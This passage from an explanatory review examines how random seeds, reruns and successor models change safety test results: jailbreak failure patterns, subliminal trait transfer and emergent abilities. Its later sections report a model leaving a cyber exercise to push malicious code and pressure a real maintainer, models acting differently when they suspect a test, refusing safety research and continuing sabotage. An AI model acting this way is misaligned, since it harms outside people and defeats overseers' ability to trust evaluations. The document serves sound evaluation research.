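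Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces a base model, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own random seed. Two chatbots post-trained from the same base model are forks of one pretraining run, but they come from separate runs if each has its own base model, even one pretrained on the same data.

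### Equal scores that hide different behaviour

Some early evidence came from repeating only the last stage of training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of one small added layer differed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

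D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each base model (trained it further on a specific task) 20 times. On a task that required working out what a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Their reliance on gender stereotypes varied much more. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar values. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this correlation, so it could not have been used to pick the least stereotyped model.

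D'Amour and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. If R(f) is the error of model f on such data, R* is the lowest error the procedure can reach and ε is a difference too small to matter, these models form the set

F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R* + ε }

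Members of F* score about the same on the usual test, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one a run produces. But these members may behave very differently on other inputs.

Other defects arise because they improve a model's score on the data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in images used to train one diagnostic system, so a model could score better by relying on the marks. Such a defect should appear in every good run, and careful testing of a single run could reveal it. But measuring how much an underspecified behaviour varies requires several runs.

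### Fifty pretraining runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made repeated pretraining much easier to study. They took five small models from an existing family, with 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and pretrained each of them nine more times. Only the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training text changed. Together with the originals, this gives ten runs at each of five sizes, with about 7,000 saved states.

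Average scores were mostly very similar from run to run, but the runs often chose different answers to the same question. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 when two models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, κ rose to about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

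Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest model size, had unusual accuracy, and only these two had sudden spikes in training error. Someone who trained only one of the ten seeds at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an unrepresentative model, although ten runs are too few to estimate how common such failures are.

van der Wal and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could read information about grammar and topic from the internal activity of different runs about equally well. As with AlphaZero, the researchers fitted new classifiers to each network, so the runs may still store this information differently.

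Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten runs at each size through training. They compared the probabilities that two runs, p and q, give to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens s of p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) )

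This measure is zero when two runs make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in text the models had not trained on, and found four phases.

| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | all tokens about equally likely | hardly changes |
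| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | tokens in proportion to how common they are | rises quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | tokens that begin to depend on the context | falls quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | tokens that depend increasingly on context | rises slowly in larger models |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even while they were becoming less alike across runs. Models that have learned only how common each word is must all make nearly the same predictions. Once they start to use context, they can all improve while making different mistakes.

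In the last phase, the larger models became more alike again, and did so faster the larger they were, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Runs came to agree well on common words and on function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words ended further apart than at the start. An average over ordinary text may therefore overstate how well two runs agree on unusual inputs, such as the prompts in many safety tests. None of these models had learned to refuse requests, so this research could not test whether refusals vary in the same way.

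### 150 models with the same safety training

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested whether a second pretraining run, given the same safety training, would fail on the same prompts as the first. They started with 75 base models from an earlier project, DataDecide, which had pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets. The datasets differ in sources, filtering and mixing. Everything else in the training was the same, so each dataset corresponds to one recipe. Every model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

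The researchers then post-trained every base model twice, changing only the order of the examples:

25 recipes × 3 pretraining runs × 2 post-training runs = 150 models

In post-training, the models first learned from examples of good responses, including 110,800 safety examples, and then from pairs in which one response was better than the other.

Chang and colleagues tested the models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts from published collections. These prompts are designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and an AI model called WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal. A prompt's failure rate for a given model is the share of that model's coherent answers that were not refusals. The researchers compared two models by correlating their failure rates across the prompts.

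Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not have a correlation of exactly 1. To correct for this, the researchers measured how well each model agreed with itself. They split its answers into two halves and correlated the failure rates from each half. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 answers is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

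For models a and b with an uncorrected correlation of r, the corrected correlation is

r / √(ρ(a) × ρ(b))

For example, the first twelve models they trained had an average reliability of about 0.945. The uncorrected correlation was 0.930 between forks of one pretraining run and 0.767 between separate runs. Dividing both by 0.945 gives corrected correlations of about 0.98 and 0.81.

### Which prompts succeed

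Across all 25 recipes, the average corrected correlations were as follows.

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same recipe and same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Same recipe, separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Different recipes | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation from 0.984 to 0.811, a drop of 0.173. Changing the data as well lowers it to 0.779, a further drop of only 0.032. The first drop is about 5.4 times as large as the second. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

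This ratio can make separate runs sound more different than they are. Suppose a model's list of failure rates is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the models, one from the dataset, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training run. The correlation between two models is roughly the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Under this assumption, about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all 150 models. The dataset contributes about 3%, the pretraining run 17% and the order of the post-training examples less than 2%. A prompt that often succeeds on one model therefore usually has some success on models from other runs.

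The differences between runs matter more to someone who wants to know about particular attacks. Some of the prompts came from 91 attack templates, so Chang and colleagues could compare rankings as well as single prompts.

| Comparison between two models | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that succeeds at least 90% of the time on one also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% |
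| Both have the same most effective template | 67% | 27% |
| A template's lead of 10 to 20 points on one is reversed on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% |

Only about 0.2% of attack prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on a model from another run of the same recipe. Attacks that worked on one model are therefore a sensible place to start testing a rerun, but the rerun's worst weakness will often differ from the first model's.

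The failure rates were distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and searched a second set of 75 models for the one with the most similar failure rates. It was always the other fork of the same run. With only 50 random prompts, the match was still correct 98% of the time. A similar method identified the dataset of a model from an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

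Part of the difference between runs seems to take a fairly simple form inside the models. For each model, the researchers found a direction in its internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. They then adjusted one model's activity along its own direction, prompt by prompt, to match the corresponding values from a model from another run. Changing this one number per prompt closed about 49% of the gap between the two models' correlation and the correlation expected between forks. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike. The experiment covered only one dataset and 12 pairings, but it suggests that models from separate runs may refuse by similar means but differ in which prompts they treat as harmful.

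### The judge, the safety data and the size of the models

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which a correction based on human labels reduced to 27.8%. These errors could have distorted the comparison, because two forks often write almost the same answer and WildGuard may then misclassify both. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher between forks than between separate runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). With WildGuard's labels on the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The effect is therefore probably real in those four models, but WildGuard's errors may have inflated it.

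The contrast between forks and separate runs also depends on keeping the safety training the same. Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples with others from public collections and post-trained three of the base models again. Forks trained on the new examples still agreed more than separate runs did, by 0.178. But the correlation between two models from the same pretraining run was only 0.558 when their safety examples differed, well below the 0.811 between separate runs with identical safety training.

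Most of that fall came from one source of test prompts, and the removed examples included training prompts from the same source. On the other source, the correlation between models that shared a pretraining run was still high, at 0.821. The new examples also cut the average failure rate, as scored by the judge, from 0.49 to 0.25. A developer who changes the safety data therefore has at least as much reason to test again as one who only repeats pretraining.

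All 150 models come from one family of pretraining runs and have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The researchers found a similar gap between forks and separate runs in smaller models (0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million), but this range of sizes is too narrow to predict what happens in much larger models.

### Why the same seed gives a different run

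A new pretraining seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. If those changes caused the differences between runs, runs with the same seed should not differ. Chang and colleagues therefore pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, keeping the initial weights and data order identical.

After post-training, the average correlation between these three runs was 0.844. On the same dataset, it was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between forks. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap:

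(0.844 − 0.814) / (0.985 − 0.814) ≈ 0.18

Runs from the same seed can still diverge because graphics processors carry out many calculations at once and do not always add the results in the same order. Computers round numbers as they go, so a different order can change the last digits of a sum. In a short test with three runs from one seed, the weights differed by a few millionths of their overall size after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of full pretraining, the first repeated run was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be. The researchers suspect that a calculation in the network's attention mechanism starts the divergence, but they did not establish this.

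These runs come close to Beatty's version of the replay, unlike Avida runs repeated with one seed. Their final results differed from one another almost as much as those of runs that started differently, which is good evidence for the unpredictability version of contingency.

Even the small remaining similarity may be partly chance. On harmless prompts, the three runs with the same seed correlated less with each other than runs with different seeds did, averaging 0.819 compared with 0.851. The researchers also trained runs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order with another run. Sharing either one made no detectable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 when the runs shared neither.

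Developers who want to preserve a model whose behaviour they have tested must therefore save its weights. Retraining with the same code, data and seed would not recreate it unless the developers also forced the hardware to calculate in a fixed order, which was not done in these runs.

### How often a model fails

The dataset hardly affected which prompts succeeded but had more influence on how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues found that the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates, the base model within a recipe for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. A developer might therefore make a model safer on average by choosing better data, but which prompts still succeeded would depend mostly on the run.

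These percentages are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a different AI judge, the recipe accounted for 23% and the base model for 49%, which reverses their order. The evidence that all three matter is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of them.

The same analysis indicates how many models a developer needs in order to compare two recipes. Within a recipe, average failure rates varied between base models with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, and between post-training runs of one base model with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If a developer pretrains n base models and post-trains each of them m times, the standard error of the recipe's average is

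√( 2.7² / n + 2.1² / (n × m) )

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for testing several XLand lineages. With one model, the standard error is 3.44 points before rounding. Three base models, each post-trained once, reduce it to 3.44 / √3 = 1.99 points. Post-training one base model four times reduces it only to 2.93 points, because the first term stays the same. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 12 base models.

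An error of 3.44 points is large here because the averages of the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Repeating pretraining is more informative than repeating only post-training, but each new pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for post-training an existing base model.

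### Fine-tuning a finished model

Chance can affect a model again after its developer releases it. Many users fine-tune models on their own data, which can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two general-purpose datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests, and its harmfulness score was the share it fulfilled.

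Fine-tuning substantially raised the average score for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The widest range was for the smaller model, which scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through the same dataset. The seed may not account for the whole difference, because the models also chose their words partly at random during the test. Even so, a researcher who compared one model fine-tuned with a proposed safeguard to one fine-tuned without it could easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement of several points.

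Larger models also show this kind of variation, at least in their capabilities. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models with about 20 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. The models from all three runs still reasoned in Greek.

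The fine-tuning data contained about 59,000 examples of reasoning, nearly all in Greek, so training acted directly on the language of the reasoning. As in the bacterial experiments, the trait under direct pressure was the one that repeated. Safety training also acts directly on refusals, but only for the prompts in its examples. The close agreement between forks in Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that refusals on new prompts depend heavily on what the base model had already learned.

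## Whether a finding carries over to a larger or later model

Developers rarely pretrain a model twice just to compare the results. They want a better model, so the next one is usually larger, trained on different data, or an extension of the one they already have. Test results from the old model then apply to the new one only if they hold despite these deliberate changes as well as chance differences.

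### Trained afresh or built from a predecessor

If a developer trains a successor from scratch, whatever the two models have in common comes from the recipe, which includes the text, the safety examples and the training methods. No weights pass from the old model to the new one, so an accident in the old run cannot carry over directly. Reusing the old seed does not change this, because the initial weights it produces in networks of different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

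A developer can also build the successor by training its predecessor further, starting from weights that already produce the old habits. A habit may last if it has little effect on the new training score. OpenAI Five, for instance, kept many of its early characteristics through more than twenty rounds of surgery. But models with shared ancestry can still behave differently. Forks of one pretraining run agreed much less about jailbreaks when their safety examples differed.

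Distillation, which passes on behaviour but not weights, lies somewhere between these two routes.

Scale can change a trait in all three cases. A larger network may learn something a smaller one could not, or succeed at a plan where its predecessor failed. The repeated pretraining runs provide little evidence about this, because Chang et al. and Fehlauer et al. compared sizes only among small models.

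### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, even though the models' overall training error falls smoothly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many of these jumps reflect chance, because researchers usually train only one model at each size.

To test this, they trained small networks to add or to count, using 200 seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, so the scores had two peaks with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped at one particular size.

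The scoring could have created the two peaks, because it counted an answer with one wrong digit as entirely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured each network's largest error on any single digit, which changes continuously, and the networks still fell into two groups.

Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, but most runs still failed until the networks were larger. A failed run therefore doesn't show that a network of that size can't do the task.

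In the counting task, making the networks wider at first lowered the average score and later raised it. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, and only the share of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered. Someone with a few runs at each size might have concluded that larger networks were worse at counting.

### How an average can rise smoothly or jump

Suppose that every run either learns a skill and scores 90, or fails to learn it and scores 10. If a share p of the runs learn it, the average score is

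10(1 − p) + 90p = 10 + 80p

The table applies this to two invented skills at six model sizes.

| Model size | Skill A: share that learn it | Skill A: average | Skill A: most common score | Skill B: share that learn it | Skill B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14 | 10 | 5% | 14 |
| 2 | 20% | 26 | 10 | 5% | 14 |
| 3 | 40% | 42 | 10 | 5% | 14 |
| 4 | 60% | 58 | 90 | 95% | 86 |
| 5 | 80% | 74 | 90 | 95% | 86 |
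| 6 | 95% | 86 | 90 | 95% | 86 |

The average for skill A climbs steadily, although no run scores near 42 or 58. The average for skill B jumps because the chance of learning it jumps. Someone who trained one model at each size could easily mistake skill A's pattern for skill B's, because their six scores for skill A would have about a 55% chance of showing a single clean jump from 10 to 90. That jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes.

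If skill A were dangerous, a score of 10 at size 3 would not be very reassuring, because two in five reruns at that size would have the skill, and so would three in five models of the next size.

### Evidence from larger networks

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to pretrain large models hundreds of times, so they took two existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, gave the last layers new random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. Each model's runs started with the same pretrained weights in the other layers, so they probably vary less than complete reruns would.

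When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the 80 restarts of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it could not produce an answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With the same mixture, all the restarts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the larger model also went through the data five times instead of twice.

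Scale had a different effect in an experiment where networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules. One moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the wrong rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

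Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on such sentences, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks were individually more consistent but differed more from one another. Changing the data could also abruptly change how likely a run was to learn the correct rule. When sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant data, the average score rose from near zero to about 80%, yet some runs still learned the wrong rule.

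The grammar results come from small networks and artificial sentences, and nobody has trained a leading model from hundreds of seeds, but safety training can be ambiguous in the same way. Examples that reward a model for being honest may also fit the rule of being honest only when someone might check. A larger successor could follow one of these rules more strictly than its predecessor did, and the grammar results don't establish that it would be the intended one.

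### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When developers distil a model, they train a student on a teacher's outputs, usually chosen for what the student should learn. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that other traits can pass to the student unnoticed, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on these numbers, and it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, even though the numbers contain no reference to cats.

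*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the controls that Cloud and colleagues used. Filtering out explicit references to the animal did not stop the transfer. Shuffling the numbers among the teacher's answers sharply reduced it, which suggests that their order carried much of the signal. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that started from independent initial weights.

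Their mathematical account explains why a shared start should help. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is a small change that includes the trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs on that input then differ by about Jd. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

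d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whatever the input is about, so training on numbers can also move the student towards the teacher's other traits. If the two models started from different weights, d is no longer a small change from the student's own weights, and overlap is not guaranteed.

Tang and colleagues tested how much history a teacher and student must share for the effect to appear. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, filtered the numbers the teachers generated, and trained students on them that shared more or less of their teacher's history. Most of the models were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, including some of the PolyPythias runs. For each kind of teacher-student pair, the table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than every control student, and how far those students typically rose above their own controls.

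| What differs between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size (160 million and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but it was far weaker without one. Even changing the order of the pretraining data removed most of it. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate how much transfer happens in practice.

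Students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage in another form of distillation, where the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the teacher's probabilities can favour the animal's name even where the text never mentions it. In a related test, removing animal names from the training signal cut the transfer sharply, so much of this signal was less hidden than the one in the numbers.

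Later work has found the effect in more cases and disputed its cause. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of only continuing number sequences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA, which counts against the strongest form of that claim.

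Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in small or mid-sized models. Still, it shows that a developer cannot assume a new network is independent of its predecessor if it was trained on the predecessor's outputs. The developer also cannot rely on such training to preserve a good trait, because most of the transfers between different models were weak.

### One scenario on eight models

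Capable models now follow one another within months, so researchers can compare successive releases directly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute found that nobody was harmed.

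In October, UK AISI presented a follow-up study in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes a test of eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a permitted target and a summary of its failed attempts so far. The researchers recorded how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

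| Developer | Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

No model's result was a good guide to its successors' results. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery in 500 runs, but GPT-6 Astra attempted one in about a third of its runs. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the eight models, while the three Claude models released after it hardly ever attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about how the models were trained, so they could not tell how much of each change came from the training recipe, scale or chance.

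The models' written reasoning is a clue to which low attack rates might not carry over to a later model. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable successor may overcome a practical obstacle, so a low rate that depends on one is weak evidence that the successor's rate will also be low.

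The researchers also replayed the original incident. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, summarised the work so far and let other models continue from there. These replays are forks of a single session, except that a different model takes over. The researchers varied how many statements in the summary made clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Across ten models, the attack continued in 42% of 2,250 replays.

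Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios, but they often did in these replays, even where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued. The low rates in the scenarios may therefore be partly because the models seldom reached the point of attacking, rather than because they would have stopped there.

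### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The newer Claude models also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs.

This matters because a model may behave better when it suspects that someone is judging its conduct. If a is the share of runs in which it suspects this, u its attack rate when it doesn't and v its attack rate when it does, then

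observed attack rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in none of the runs where it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, its observed attack rate is 58.8%. If its successor suspects a test in 98% of runs but is otherwise identical, the observed rate falls to 1.2%. The successor would appear much safer, although it is just as likely to attack when it doesn't suspect a test.

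Looking only at runs where the model states no suspicion of a test doesn't fully solve the problem, because few such runs may remain and a model can suspect a test without writing this down. The newer models' stated reasons are not decisive either, since a model that expects to be judged might also write that an attack is out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

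Another kind of suspicion can raise the rate, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do outside a test. The institute still counts such attacks as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

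Some of the improvement in Claude models is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the test. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of a different incident involving Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large drop, but proportionally much smaller than the drop from 60% to 0.3% in the institute's scenarios.

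Other behaviors have also changed quickly between releases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found that Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. In a later round, UK AISI saw almost no such refusals from Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. That round also placed models partway through sabotaging such research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

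### When one model's tests may stand for another's

Some rules allow developers to rely on earlier tests. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts one of the most capable models on the market, but developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to the risks.

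The code relaxes two requirements for models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Developers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they can claim an exemption if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies. The comparison rests on benchmark scores and architecture, and in practice a developer can usually make it only with its own models. Developers also don't have to publish summaries of the safety framework and model report for such models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

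Under the code, developers also choose trigger points for lighter tests, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or number of users with access, among other things. They must review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" or a serious incident has involved a similar model.

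Developers have begun to include such conditions in their documents. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 but designed the analysis to cover later models with "similar capabilities and risk profiles". It judged that Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a separate heading for similarly safe models in a template that other developers can adapt.

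Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier models as one of several reasons for thinking that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

There is a good practical case for relying on earlier tests. The institute needed 500 long runs to measure one kind of misconduct in Mythos 5, and a full assessment covers many kinds. If every small update required repeating all of this testing, developers might delay updates that fix safety problems, and evaluators would have less time for substantially new models. The evidence from pretraining also supports relying on earlier tests for closely related models, since forks with the same safety training failed on almost the same jailbreaks.

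The case for carrying a finding over is weaker when the new model merely resembles its predecessor, since even Chang and colleagues' reruns of one recipe usually differed in their worst weakness. Similar benchmark scores are reasonable evidence that the new model has no new dangerous skill, provided the benchmarks measure that skill. They are much poorer evidence of how the model will use its skills, because models with equal scores can use them differently.

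Small changes can also add up. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it and accepts an increase of two percentage points in a failure rate, five updates could raise that rate by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the last fully assessed model would prevent this, but it would not reveal a new failure that the original tests did not cover.

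## Forking a run and counting runs: how to test whether a finding would recur

Developers who use tests of an old model to judge a new one assume that the findings would recur. They can check this by forking an existing run, or by repeating the whole procedure from the start several times and counting how often the finding recurs. Forking takes less compute, but it shows only what was still undecided when the run was forked.

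### The proposal from 2020

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed forking an open-ended search under different seeds to see how far the forks diverge. They noted that earlier work on chance and history in evolving programs, including Taylor and Hallam's, had not looked at safety or at recent open-ended searches. They wanted researchers to start with low-stakes but representative systems, well before any search could produce a very powerful agent.

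Six years later, nobody appears to have published this experiment for a safety property. Ferguson and Lalejini list replay studies of drug resistance, extinction, learning and several other outcomes, but none of safety. Research on language models has come closer, but Chang and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had repeated a whole pretraining run and checked whether the same jailbreaks still worked.

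The analysis would be fairly simple. Researchers would choose a trait they can score, such as the share of tasks on which an agent exploits an error in its scoring. They would then fork several runs at time t, and also complete several full reruns. After they subtract measurement error, the share of the variation already settled by time t is

settled(t) = 1 − (average variance among forks from the same state) / (variance among full reruns)

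Suppose full reruns have a standard deviation of 10 points and forks from the halfway stage have a standard deviation of 5. Then 1 − 25/100, or 75%, of the variance was determined by the halfway stage. This estimate requires forks from several runs, because outcomes might vary more after the halfway stage in some runs than in others.

### Splitting a network's training

Researchers have forked the training of ordinary neural networks many times, mostly to study how training works. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for k steps, made two copies of each, and finished training the copies on data in different random orders. They then blended the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in varying proportions:

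W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1

If the blends work about as well as the two copies of the network, both copies lie in one connected region of good solutions. If the blends have higher error, a barrier separates the copies. Frankle and colleagues counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

When training was split at the very start, all but the smallest network ended up with an error barrier between the two copies so high that some blends of their weights did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared when training was split later.

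| Network | Image collection | Share of training after which copies stayed connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Later forks also have less time to diverge, a complication they share with replays that have a fixed deadline. Frankle and colleagues tested whether this affected their results for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every copy for a full-length run after the split, regardless of when the split occurred, and found that the results did not change.

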